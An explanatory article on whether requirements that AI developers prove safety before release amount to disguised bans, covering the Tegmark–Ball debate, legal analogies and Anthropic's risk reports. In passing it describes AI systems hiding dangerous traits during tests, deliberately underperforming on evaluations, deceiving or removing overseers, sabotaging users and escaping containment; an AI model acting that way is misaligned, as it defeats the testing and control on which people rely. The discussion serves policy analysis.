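# The "ban in disguise" critique of affirmative AI safety requirements

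## Affirmative safety requirements and the charge against them

An affirmative safety requirement requires a developer to show, before building or releasing a system, that its risk is below an accepted level. Governments apply such rules to medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Some AI researchers and campaigners want the same for the most powerful AI systems, which they fear could help terrorists make biological weapons or escape human control. Critics answer that nobody can show this today, so the rule is a "ban in disguise" and has the drawbacks of a ban. The industry did not always share this view. In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, openly advocated licensing for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Political opinion in Washington has since turned against regulation, then partly back towards it.

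Affirmative safety requirements are easier to understand alongside liability and disclosure rules. Suppose a company has trained a model that might be able to guide an amateur through making a lethal virus. Under liability, the company may release the model, and anyone it harms can sue. The prospect of damages gives the company a reason to be careful, but only up to the value of everything it owns. Under a disclosure rule, the company must publish what it knows. According to LawAI, a legal think tank, the usual documents are a safety framework, which sets out how the company evaluates and handles catastrophic risks, and a model card, which accompanies the release of a particular model. A company that publishes alarming test results has complied with a pure disclosure rule and may still release the model. Under an affirmative safety requirement, the company must persuade a regulator before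 releasing it.

The choice therefore matters most when nobody knows how dangerous the model is, because the developer can then sell it under liability and disclosure rules but not under an affirmative requirement.

Lawyers would say that the requirement shifts the burden of proof, meaning the duty to produce the evidence. Whoever bears the burden loses if the evidence is missing, so a drug company that has run no trials cannot sell its drug, even if no one has found anything wrong with it. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be, and in AI proposals it ranges from "reasonable care" to "no risk". In court, a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claim usually has only to be more likely true than false. A legislature could put the burden on AI developers and still set a low standard, and much of the dispute over disguised bans comes from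 people who treat these two choices as one.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. For example, a developer might argue that its model cannot help a bioterrorist because it failed every test of the relevant laboratory knowledge. Under premarket approval, nobody may sell a product until a regulator has accepted the evidence for it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new prescription drugs this way. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In spring 2024 these included GPT-4o and Claude 3, so a rule for "frontier models" covers different products each year.

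### The proposal in its fullest form

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) is the most complete academic statement of the idea. Regulators would list large-scale risks and set the highest acceptable probability for each. Developers would have to show regulators that their development and deployment practices keep each risk below its limit. The example limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control; 1 in 10,000 for misinformation and widespread discrimination; and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock or an unprecedented concentration of power. The paper offers these numbers only as illustrations and does not specify the period they cover. That omission matters because if the 1 in 100,000 limit applies to each model, and companies release a hundred models in a year, the combined risk could reach about 1 in 1,000 a year.

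What would a developer put in front of the regulator? Wasil and colleagues sort the evidence into four kinds:

- Behavioural evidence comes from the model's outputs. Testers try many varied and hostile prompts, or run "sandwiching" experiments, in which a novice trains the system through feedback and an expert then checks whether it learned the task or merely learned to satisfy the novice.
- Cognitive evidence comes from inside the model. A system might behave well only when it detects a test, so the authors suggest a trial for the developer's own tools: mix honest models with models trained to disobey when nobody is watching, compare them only on inputs where both give identical answers, and see whether the tools can tell them apart.
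- Developmental evidence concerns the training process, ideally mathematical guarantees that whatever comes out of it will stay within known bounds.
- Operational evidence concerns the company: whether thieves could steal the model, whether staff take safety seriously, and whether managers and officials could halt a dangerous system quickly.

The proposal's most careful advocates acknowledged in 2024 that research into the internal workings of models had not yet produced anything that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case, and that no known method could guarantee that a powerful model reports its beliefs accurately. This admission is very useful to critics because it means the advocates were asking for some evidence that no company could then supply.

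They answer by pointing to the industries they borrow from. American regulators want the risk of death from a reactor accident to stay below 0.1% of certain other risks the population already faces, and reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. The international standard for electronic safety systems grades failures by yearly frequency, from "frequent" (more than 1 in 1,000) to "incredible" (less than 1 in 10 million), and grades consequences by deaths and injuries. Even infant cribs need positive evidence of safety before they can be sold. Wasil and colleagues conclude from these cases that engineers' poor understanding of a system is itself a risk. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who argued after the Challenger disaster that space shuttles' surviving earlier flights with eroded seals did not guarantee that later flights would be safe.

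The comparison with nuclear reactors supports affirmative safety requirements only up to a point. Reactor engineers can estimate the probability of a meltdown from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable failure rates from which to estimate the risk of losing control of an AI system. The paper partly concedes this by noting that complex, tightly coupled systems are especially hard to govern.

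Wasil and colleagues contrast their scheme with the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is voluntary and sets no limits on risk. Federal law still relied on voluntary measures in December 2026. A June executive order had created a 30-day government review of new models, but with no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The administration's later accord with the leading developers was also nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Several bills were before Congress, including Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes as a full licensing regime with approval before release.

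### The Statement on Superintelligence

Participants in an online forum made the "ban in disguise" charge as early as 2023, but it reached a wide audience only after 22 October 2025. On that day, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition should not be lifted before scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be developed safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and tens of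 thousands of other people.

The signatories did not agree on whether the Statement was a ban or a safety standard. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who denied that the Statement was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and saw only a demand for adequate safety measures. The text he signed, however, uses the word "prohibition", and its condition about public support has nothing to do with engineering, so a company with a flawless safety case could still fail it. The Statement also does not name a regulator to receive the evidence or say how much consensus is enough.

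Dean Ball objected within days that the Statement was silly and counterproductive. Ball is a policy analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects the exchange that followed. Ball said he would have kept quiet about a call never to build superintelligence at all. "It is the 'until proven safe' issue that concerns me," he wrote, because he could not see how existing research would proceed under such a clause. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who had signed the Statement and had thought the clause was a concession to people like Ball. Ball offered to discuss the matter live with Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who leads the institute.

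### The debate between Tegmark and Ball

The two debated late in 2025 on the podcast Doom Debates, and its host, Liron Shapira, published the transcript as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Tegmark opened by defending the Statement. He said that sellers of drugs, cars and aircraft must satisfy independent scientists that the benefits outweigh the harms, and that superintelligence should be treated the same way.

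Ball objected to the word "ban" because a statute would have to define superintelligence, and he thought any definition would catch systems that people want. He described one such system that had solved the open problems of mathematics, sped up many sciences, and outdone every human at coding and legal reasoning. He expected something like it by about 2030 and saw no reason to think it would seize power. In practice, he said, legislators would end up allowing GPT-6 and forbidding GPT-7. He also argued that scientists cannot learn whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one, so the ban would need an exception for some approved group, which would then hold a monopoly.

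Tegmark then changed the proposal, replying that the law need not define superintelligence. It could instead list the harms that society will not accept, such as teaching terrorists to make bioweapons or overthrowing the US government, and require the company to demonstrate to an "FDA for AI" that its system would not cause them. A company that could not demonstrate this would have to come back when it could. Ball said that Tegmark now wanted "a kind of licensing regime" in place of a ban. Tegmark agreed, and said he based the idea on how other technologies are regulated.

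Ball raised two objections that come close to claiming that the licence and the ban would have the same effect, though he never said so explicitly. One concerned what a company could demonstrate. He said aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive statements about parts, such as that the metal in a turbine blade meets a particular technical standard, rather than proof that a plane will never crash. He doubted that anyone could write such statements for a system that does almost everything. Tegmark answered with the example of nuclear reactors, where the government sets one number for the risk of a meltdown and leaves the engineering to the company. That example shows that a regulator can state a demand simply, but not that an AI company could meet it.

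The other objection was political. Ball argued that a regulator with authority over general-purpose AI would not limit itself to extinction and bioweapons, because workers and firms that stood to lose from the technology would press it to block models that cost jobs. The worry has some basis in the advocates' own writing, since Wasil and colleagues list economic shock among their example risks. Ball said that if the nine justices of the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, he would oppose the law but would not worry about the results. But he thought a panel of union representatives and other stakeholders, voting on whether a model was good for the economy, might well reject a beneficial one. Tegmark granted that such decisions could become very political. He said he would be happy to begin with a single light requirement, a quantitative case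 that the system will not overthrow the government.

Ball and Tegmark disagreed less than the title of their debate suggests. Ball accepted that lawsuits cannot handle the worst cases, because a pandemic that cost $100 trillion would bankrupt OpenAI and leave most of the damage unpaid. He preferred to regulate at physical bottlenecks, such as the companies that make DNA to order. In the fuller transcript, Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he said he had opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic AI risks, but supported the more tailored SB 53 a year later, after seeing from OpenAI's o1 model how fast dangerous abilities could grow. He thought that if researchers devised a credible test for the risks that worried Tegmark, companies would run it without any law. But he opposed requiring a regulator's prior approval.

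The disagreement between Ball and Tegmark reflected very different estimates of the danger. Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%, a figure he later said he had made up on the spot. Tegmark put the chance of losing control of superintelligence at over 90% unless governments impose something like an FDA. Almost any licensing regime will seem too burdensome to someone who accepts Ball's estimate, while someone who accepts Tegmark's will think almost any delay is justified.

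Critics say that requiring proof of safety does three kinds of harm, and Ball touched on each. First, it delays useful systems or prevents them altogether. Ball predicted that a new regime would "stave off a lot of wonderful possibilities". Second, it entrenches established companies, because large firms can afford compliance more easily than small ones and because whole businesses grow up around the procedure, as Ball said had happened with the FDA's clinical trials. Third, it gives power to unelected experts. Tegmark's design does leave the verdict to a panel of independent specialists, chosen because they have no money at stake.

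In his reply to the first of these charges, Tegmark made the most important concession of the debate, that he expected the requirement to stop superintelligence for as long as the science lagged behind. He imagined several classes of AI system, with very easy requirements for the lowest and heavy ones for the highest, and expected a golden age of medical treatments and self-driving cars to follow. Only the race to superintelligence would slow down noticeably, because there "nobody would be able to make a safety case yet". He said a 20-year wait would be fine. Ball feared for the model one step below superintelligence, a GPT-7 that cures diseases, displaces workers and has to go before the same regulator.

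## When a safety requirement amounts to a ban

Ball's worry about GPT-7 is one case of a general argument, which has four steps:

1. The rule requires a developer to show that its system is safe enough before building or releasing it.
2. No developer can now show this.
3. A rule that nobody can satisfy forbids the activity it covers.
4. Therefore the rule is a ban.

Anyone who accepts the first three statements has to accept the fourth, at least while developers cannot meet the requirement. What a rule requires depends on its wording, and some proposals require much less than others. Whether developers can meet it depends on the state of safety testing. Even if they cannot, critics still need the claim that a rule nobody can satisfy is a prohibition, and people who argue about that claim often mean different things by "ban".

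### The exchange on LessWrong

Akash (2023), in *Reframing the burden of proof*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised the idea that a company may release any model in which outside testers have found nothing wrong. Akash argued that tests might miss dangerous traits, especially in a model that hides them, and that the testers have less money, expertise and access than the companies they check. Akash wanted companies to provide evidence of safety and a government body to review it, but conceded in a footnote that nobody yet had concrete answers about what evidence would show, beyond a reasonable doubt, that a model is safe. Until companies could develop tests to show this, Akash wrote, "we should err on the side of caution."

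One reader replied that if Akash wanted to ban AI development, Akash should say so. Akash answered that a duty to show safety beyond a reasonable doubt seemed quite different from a ban. The reader responded that nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like, so the most obvious reading of the proposal was that all AI development would stop. The reader thought such a rule would make sense if people already knew that some types of model were safe and wanted to make developers use them.

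The critic also argued that the rule would be a full ban if officials enforced it as written, and would probably have little to do with safety if they enforced it loosely. Under loose enforcement, a company might send regulators a six-thousand-page "proof", which would mean that only firms with compliance departments could develop AI. Or it might prove something narrow, such as that its model will never print a racial slur.

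The dilemma holds only if there is no standard between proof and paperwork, and medicine has one. Drug companies run trials on a limited number of patients, which don't prove that a drug is harmless, and the FDA weighs the side effects against the benefits. This works because trials distinguish harmful drugs from harmless ones much better than guesswork would. So the critic's question comes down to whether AI developers have a comparable way to tell harmful systems from harmless ones.

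Another reader suggested the term "burden of evidence", and predicted that a company would report how much effort it had put into attacking its own model without finding a problem. Such a rule would ban nothing, but it is close to the practice Akash wanted to replace, since a model would still pass because nobody had found a fault in it. Some readers wanted a stricter standard. Greg Colbourn, commenting under Akash's post, wrote that the alignment of a superintelligent system would have to be perfect, and that if any small risk remained, its release should need something like a unanimous vote at the United Nations. A single government could then block the release, however good the evidence.

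Akash's best answer came in reply to a different worry. A participant had passed on a warning that training a model never to become deceptive might be easier than catching a deceptive one, which means outwitting a capable adversary. If regulators accepted only outside tests of behaviour, companies would have little reason to work on that kind of training. Akash replied that regulators should ideally be flexible about what evidence they accept, so that a developer could point to details of its training procedure.

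This partly answers the complaint about paperwork, because evidence about training bears directly on the danger. It is a weaker answer to the charge that the requirement is a ban. Flexibility about the kind of evidence helps a developer only if at least one kind is strong enough, and Akash had already said that nobody knew what evidence would be. Flexibility also leaves companies unable to tell in advance what will satisfy the regulator.

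### Four arrangements that people call bans

The drafters of an explicit ban have to say exactly what it forbids. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, posted on the same forum in September 2025, a lawyer complained that campaigners often define the AI they want to ban as whatever could lead to human extinction. No court could apply that definition until it was too late. International controls on nuclear weapons use measurable quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and do not cover conventional weapons. The lawyer also pointed out that the EU's AI Act, which prohibits practices such as social scoring, stops companies from selling or using the systems but not from building them.

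A conditional ban ends once a stated condition is met. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for one whose conditions no company can meet on its own.

A permit regime with a default of "no" forbids an activity to anyone without permission, and officials decide each application separately, as in drug approval. In an online debate about pausing AI, one participant argued that any real pause would leave a developer free to prove its system safe and go ahead, so the difference between a pause and FDA-style approval was mostly semantic. The other thought that a pause requires developers to prove that AI in general can be safe, while an approval regime requires proof only about a particular system, but admitted that the line was blurry. In practice, officials in a permit regime can approve one good application at any time, whereas a conditional ban binds everyone until lawmakers agree to lift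 it.

Under a de facto ban, the law permits an activity on paper, but even competent applicants have no practical way to carry it out. For example, the EU approved no new genetically modified crops for several years around 2000, although its law provided for approvals.

A permit regime can turn into a de facto ban, or back again, without any change in the law, because the science or the officials' attitude may change. The text of a bill therefore cannot settle the charge alone. Five questions about how the rule works help more:

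- Does a competent applicant have a path? Imagine the best-run company in the industry, with a system that really is safe. Could it get permission through work that it knows how to do and can afford?
- Which systems does the rule block? It might cover all AI, all frontier models, or only systems that nobody has built yet.
- How long will the block last? A wait of two years for better tests is very different from a wait for a proof that may be impossible.
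- Can an applicant appeal? A court or an independent panel can ask whether officials refused because of the evidence or because they dislike the technology.
- Has the regulator said what evidence would suffice? If not, a company that fails cannot tell whether its system is dangerous or the standard is out of reach.

Whether a safety requirement amounts to a ban depends only on whether developers have a path to meeting it. If they have none, the requirement's scope and duration determine how large the ban is. A published standard and a right of appeal help outsiders find out whether a path exists.

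### Perpetual motion, viruses and phone masts

Patent law contains a requirement that nobody can satisfy. The US patent office rarely asks inventors for a working model, but it may do so for an alleged perpetual motion machine, according to its guidance as reproduced in USPTO.report's *Models, Exhibits and Specimens*. IPWatchdog's *The Patent Law of Perpetual Motion* (2011) explains that, in practice, such an inventor has no other route to a patent. The office will not examine the application until it has a prototype, which it then tests thoroughly. If more energy comes out than goes in, the application proceeds. Physics rules this out, so the requirement looks like a clear example of a ban presented as a standard.

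The inventor Joseph Newman still applied for a patent on a motor that he said produced more energy than it consumed. In 1982 the patent office's Board of Appeals rejected his application. The Board doubted that the motor could run at more than 100% efficiency, but not that a skilled worker could build it from Newman's description, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Newman v. Quigg* (1988). The National Bureau of Standards (1986), a federal laboratory, tested the device between March and June 1986 at the patent office's request, under several court orders. It measured an efficiency of at most 77%, according to a legal treatise's *Chapter §10.06 Inoperability*. The courts upheld the refusal.

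The law denied Newman a patent but did not ban his motor, which he could still build and run. An AI regulator would control whether a system could be built or released, so a critic can fairly say that refusing every AI developer would be much closer to a ban than refusing every perpetual motion patent.

Newman's case also shows that a rule nobody can satisfy is not always a ban. If his motor had worked, the laboratory's instruments would have shown it, so the test excluded only false claims. The developer of a safe AI system, by contrast, may have no instrument that can distinguish its system from a dangerous one. A rule amounts to a ban when even an applicant whose system is safe has no way to show it. If every system of some type were unsafe, a rule that stopped them all would be working as intended.

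Newman also had the advantages of a known figure to beat, a neutral laboratory to do the measuring, and the right to appeal to the Board and then to the courts. The *Statement on Superintelligence* and Tegmark's sketch of an "FDA for AI" don't specify a threshold, who would do the measuring, or how a developer could appeal.

Tegmark preferred to compare AI with research on dangerous viruses. He told Ball in the Cognitive Revolution transcript that even experiments less frightening than those some people blame for COVID-19 need a special facility and prior approval. Regulators grade such facilities from biosafety level 1 to level 4, where researchers handle viruses such as Ebola in sealed suits behind airlocks. The default is "no", and few institutions can afford to qualify. Yet dozens of level 4 laboratories operate around the world, so the system is not a ban. Laboratories can qualify because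 they have to show that the building will contain Ebola, not that the virus is harmless, and engineers know how to construct such buildings.

AI regulators could split the question in the same way. A company that cannot show that a model is safe to release might still show that it can keep the model on isolated computers and shut it down. Wasil and colleagues would count this as operational evidence. Accepting it would also partly answer Ball's worry about how safety research could continue under a ban. But containment cannot justify a public release, and a capable AI system, unlike a virus, might work out how to escape.

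Virus research has also had a conditional ban that ended. In 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it replaced the halt with case-by-case review. Tegmark noted that by the time of the debate the government had restricted the research again "until we better understand what you're doing". A temporary halt in a risky field can therefore end, although in this case another followed.

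American telecommunications law provides the most direct evidence on whether an impossible condition counts as a prohibition, because judges have had to decide the question. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 overrides state and local rules that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" a company from providing service. Congress understood that a town that could no longer ban a new phone company might burden it with permits instead. In 1997 the Federal Communications Commission, which administers the Act, read the phrase to cover any rule that "materially inhibits" a company's ability to compete on fair terms. Under that reading, a company could win without showing that the rule had shut it out completely.

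The federal appeals court for the western states was stricter in 2008, when the phone company Sprint challenged San Diego County's permit rules for wireless equipment. The judges held that a company must show an actual or effective prohibition, and that the possibility of refusal is not enough. They said a county would effectively prohibit wireless service if it required all the equipment to be underground and a company proved that the equipment works only above ground.

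The judges thus agreed with the critics that a rule nobody can satisfy amounts to a ban, but rejected a weaker claim that critics sometimes make, that a regulator with wide discretion has already imposed one. Congress also gave applicants for mast permits some of the protections listed above. Officials must put any refusal in writing and support it with substantial evidence, and the company can sue. The comparison with AI is limited because Congress wanted phone service everywhere, which is why a local rule that prevents it is unlawful. No federal law gives companies a comparable right to build superintelligence, and showing that a rule is a de facto ban would not show that the rule is wrong.

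### Which systems would be banned

Tegmark's scheme would leave most AI alone, so it is not a ban on AI. He based its levels on drug regulation, where new opioids face much higher standards than cough medicines or vitamins, and on the safety levels that some AI companies already use voluntarily. He put software that translates English into Chinese or Japanese at the bottom, because the worst likely result is embarrassment. He put an advanced system for designing DNA or proteins much higher.

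Sorting products into levels is harder for AI than for drugs, however. Cough syrup and fentanyl are different molecules, but a single general-purpose model can translate a menu and answer questions about virology. If regulators class the model by its most dangerous ability, it ends up near the top level even for people who only use it to translate. Classification can also be too lenient. Ball said that a company had sold genetically engineered bacteria for people to brush onto their teeth without consulting the FDA, because the law classed the product as a probiotic.

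*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay published by the machine-learning group fast.ai, focuses on the generality of the models. Nobody can ensure that a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm, so the essay concludes that the only way to prevent misuse of a general-purpose model is to stop people from using it directly and make them go through a tightly controlled service such as ChatGPT. On this view, developers could never show that such a model is safe, and better safety research would not end the ban.

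But the argument holds only against a rule that demands zero risk, and Wasil and colleagues' illustrative limits plainly allow some. The rule the essay warns about would also not ban AI, since it would stop companies from distributing the model itself but still let millions of people use it through a website.

At the top level of Tegmark's scheme, the licensing requirement does amount to a ban, since he admits that no developer could yet qualify. Elsewhere in the debate, he said the only solution was to make sure "no one is allowed to build it before it can be controlled". That is a conditional ban, even if an agency enforces it by rejecting applications. It is hardly disguised, since Tegmark told Ball this in public, though other advocates may be less open about their motives.

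Some researchers had already explicitly called for a prohibition. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. These agents are designed to choose whichever plan best serves a given goal over a long period. The article focuses particularly on reinforcement learning agents, which receive a numerical reward for doing well. If people can withhold the reward, a sufficiently capable agent has a strong incentive to deceive them or remove them from control.

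The case for a ban rests on the limits of testing, because an agent clever enough to recognise a test would behave well until it had passed. Michael Cohen, the lead author, told the Center for AI Policy podcast in September 2024 that researchers could spend years publishing hundreds of papers on a method that worked for every existing agent, and that none of it would apply to the first agent able to see through the method. Cohen and colleagues agree with the critics that nobody can now show such agents to be safe. They conclude that the law should forbid these agents rather than ask developers for a safety case that no honest developer could write.

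*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), a later paper on AI agents, cites the article as showing that such agents should "never be developed". But Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that governments should relax the rule as the science improves. He said some long-term planning agents would in theory be "not only benign but magnificent", though nobody knew how to make those and avoid the dangerous ones. He also accepted that his rule would stop some harmless systems, because he doubted that anyone could draw a tight boundary around the dangerous ones and thought it too risky to wait for one. The rule is therefore a ban even by the corrected test, since developers of safe agents would have no way to get them approved.

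Cohen wanted to exempt from the requirement any system trained with too little computation to be dangerous, though he could only guess at the threshold. He suggested 10 to the power of twenty-something operations, or perhaps thirty-something, which could differ by a factor of a billion. He would also have exempted systems that purely imitate people. The chatbots of the time were technically reinforcement learners, he said, but most of their strength came from imitating human text. OpenAI released o1 later the same month, and Ball credited its gains partly to reinforcement learning, so Cohen's exemption for imitators probably covers fewer leading models now than he would have expected.

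Stuart Russell, one of the article's co-authors, denied eighteen months later that the *Statement on Superintelligence* was a ban, even though it asked for much the same thing as the article. He may have meant that a prohibition that ends when engineers solve a problem is a safety standard. But the difference would not matter to a company that wanted to build such a system in the meantime, because it could not legally do so.

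*Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* proposes that governments be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it in response to worrying abilities until adequate protections exist. Governments would also set risk thresholds, codify best practices, and employ experts and auditors to assess safety cases. Developers would then have some idea of what they had to show, which they do not yet have under Tegmark's top level.

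The word "ban" therefore fits agents that might escape human control and that nobody can validly test, whether the law forbids them outright or a regulator rejects every application. It does not fit translation software or most other narrow tools. For general-purpose models between these extremes, the answer may depend on the harm in question. If a model has almost no virology knowledge, its developer can show this with a test, as long as the model has no reason to fail on purpose. The developer may have no comparable way to show that the model would not deceive its operators. A safety requirement that covered only bioweapons would then work as a permit system for this model, but extending it to loss of control could amount to a ban.

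## Whether any frontier developer could meet such a requirement today

The critics' second step is the factual claim that no developer can now show its system to be safe enough. By December 2026, there was a record to test this against. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had published a series of reports arguing that its models posed little risk of catastrophe, and METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, had reviewed several of them. Anthropic did not need anyone's approval for these reports, so they show what a willing developer can produce but not whether a strict official would accept it.

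### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

The developer of a model that might help an amateur make a lethal virus could make an inability argument, that the model lacks the knowledge to help. Or it could make a safeguards argument, that the model has the knowledge but filters, monitoring and security stop people from getting at it. Some dangers come from the model itself, such as a coding agent that plants flaws in the software of the company using it. Against these, the developer could make a trust argument, that the model could do the damage but is not disposed to.

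Inability is the easiest of these arguments to test, but it stops holding as models improve. A safeguards argument can still hold as the model improves, but only while the company keeps the safeguards running and nobody finds a way around them. Trust is the hardest to establish, because a model that meant harm would have a reason to behave well in tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, uses all three arguments. It covers four dangers and mostly concerns Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model.

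| Danger | Anthropic's main argument | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals or small groups make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Safeguards: filters check conversations as they happen, and staff fix the weaknesses that outsiders find | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups make new weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | Inability: the model could not yet help such groups | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
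| AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power or strengthens a hostile AI | Inability: the model was far from automating the work fully | Very low |
| A model sabotages the organisation that uses it | Trust: the model has no dangerous long-term goals, and the company monitors it | Very low but not negligible |

None of these ratings is a probability, so nobody can check them against limits like the 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggested. Anthropic also concluded that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test", because releasing models keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things. A regulator would probably give this argument little weight, since every applicant could make it.

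### Weapons and filters

By February, Anthropic had stopped using the inability argument for its best models when assessing the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, and relied on it only for weaker models such as Claude Sonnet 4. In a September system card, the company treated Claude Opus 5.5 as past its threshold for those weapons. In a November card, it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement but doubted that tests like those behind it would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

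Where a model is past the lower threshold, the case depends on the safeguards, which testers can attack directly. In February Anthropic set a goal of building an automated method for getting past its weapons filters that would do at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October, after comparing the method with bounties it ran between April and September. A regulator could reasonably ask for this kind of evidence, although even a thorough search for flaws cannot show that none remain.

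A much simpler failure did more damage to Anthropic's case. The company disclosed in August that its biological weapons filters had been off for eleven months in 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). It had not noticed the gap when it rated the risk in February, and it replaced that rating with a worse one. An inspector could have caught this without a theory of how neural networks work, so the episode is a better argument for outside checks than for the claim that developers cannot make the case at all.

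### A claim that expired within a year

Anthropic's argument about automated research fared worse. METR (2026) reviewed the February report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey, and METR's own research had shown that well-calibrated answers are hard to get from surveys of that kind. METR also noted that AI could substantially speed up AI research long before fully automating it.

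In the public edition of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR had access to the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in this version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, and conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

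The difference mattered because Anthropic's own safety policy set a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI was plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

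A broader study that METR published alongside its review estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). But readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

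A reviewer with access to the company's data could therefore test and correct the claim, roughly as a regulator would, without a full theory of how the models work. However, within nine months of a judgement that a model was "far from" automating research, the company announced that it had met its threshold for acceleration. A licence based on what a model cannot do would need renewal about as often as the company trained a new model.

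An inability argument also needs a test that the model fails, and evaluators are struggling to write such tests fast enough. METR measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, in hours of human expert work. The Decoder reported that METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to land in that range. In August Anthropic was less confident in its own rating of automated research, according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its best tests had saturated, meaning that models scored so well that the company could no longer learn much from the results. In November METR researchers still described the relevant abilities as getting harder to measure, in the full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

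### The missing theory

Some researchers think even good test results would prove little. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that safety tests in other industries work only because a scientific theory connects the test to later use. A regulator who crashes a car at 56 kilometres per hour also learns about every slower crash, because Newton's second law makes force proportional to deceleration. In drug trials, researchers use pharmacological theory to identify which patient traits matter, such as body weight, and so which patients to enrol.

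Nobody has an equivalent theory for a language model. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and it may pick up any pattern that helps. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a chatbot inside a children's toy. The toy refuses every dangerous request on the test, but only because each one happens to contain the word "help". It would fail if a child asked for bomb instructions without using that word. Some real image models have made a comparable mistake, answering "yes" to any question containing "Do you see a".

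Engineers also cannot simply prove that a model is safe. Stanovsky and colleagues point out that checking even a trivial property of a large language model, such as whether it always begins a sentence with a capital letter, belongs to a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently in general. They also warn that developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes a benchmark may only teach it the quirks of that benchmark.

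Drugs and cars surprise regulators too, but the paper argues that scientists can then correct their theory and the rules built on it, whereas AI researchers have no such theory. It concludes that assuring AI safety in advance is scientifically impossible for now.

The conclusion is too strong, because a tester can predict behaviour from a representative sample without a theory of its cause. American regulators approved lithium for mania in 1970, and scientists still debate how it works. Doctors can rely on the trials because future patients resemble the ones who took part. Similarly, a company that tests translation software on a fair sample of customers' documents can estimate how often it will make mistakes. The method is unreliable when future use differs from the sample, most obviously when an attacker looks for inputs that no tester thought of.

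Testers can check some claims about a specific harm under conditions that make misuse easier than it would be in ordinary use. If experts get no useful help making a virus from a model that has no filters and has had extra training on the subject, an amateur using the ordinary product probably won't either. This inference doesn't require a theory of the model's inner workings, but it is not certain, because somebody may later find a better way to draw out the model's knowledge. It also assumes that the model did not deliberately underperform during the test.

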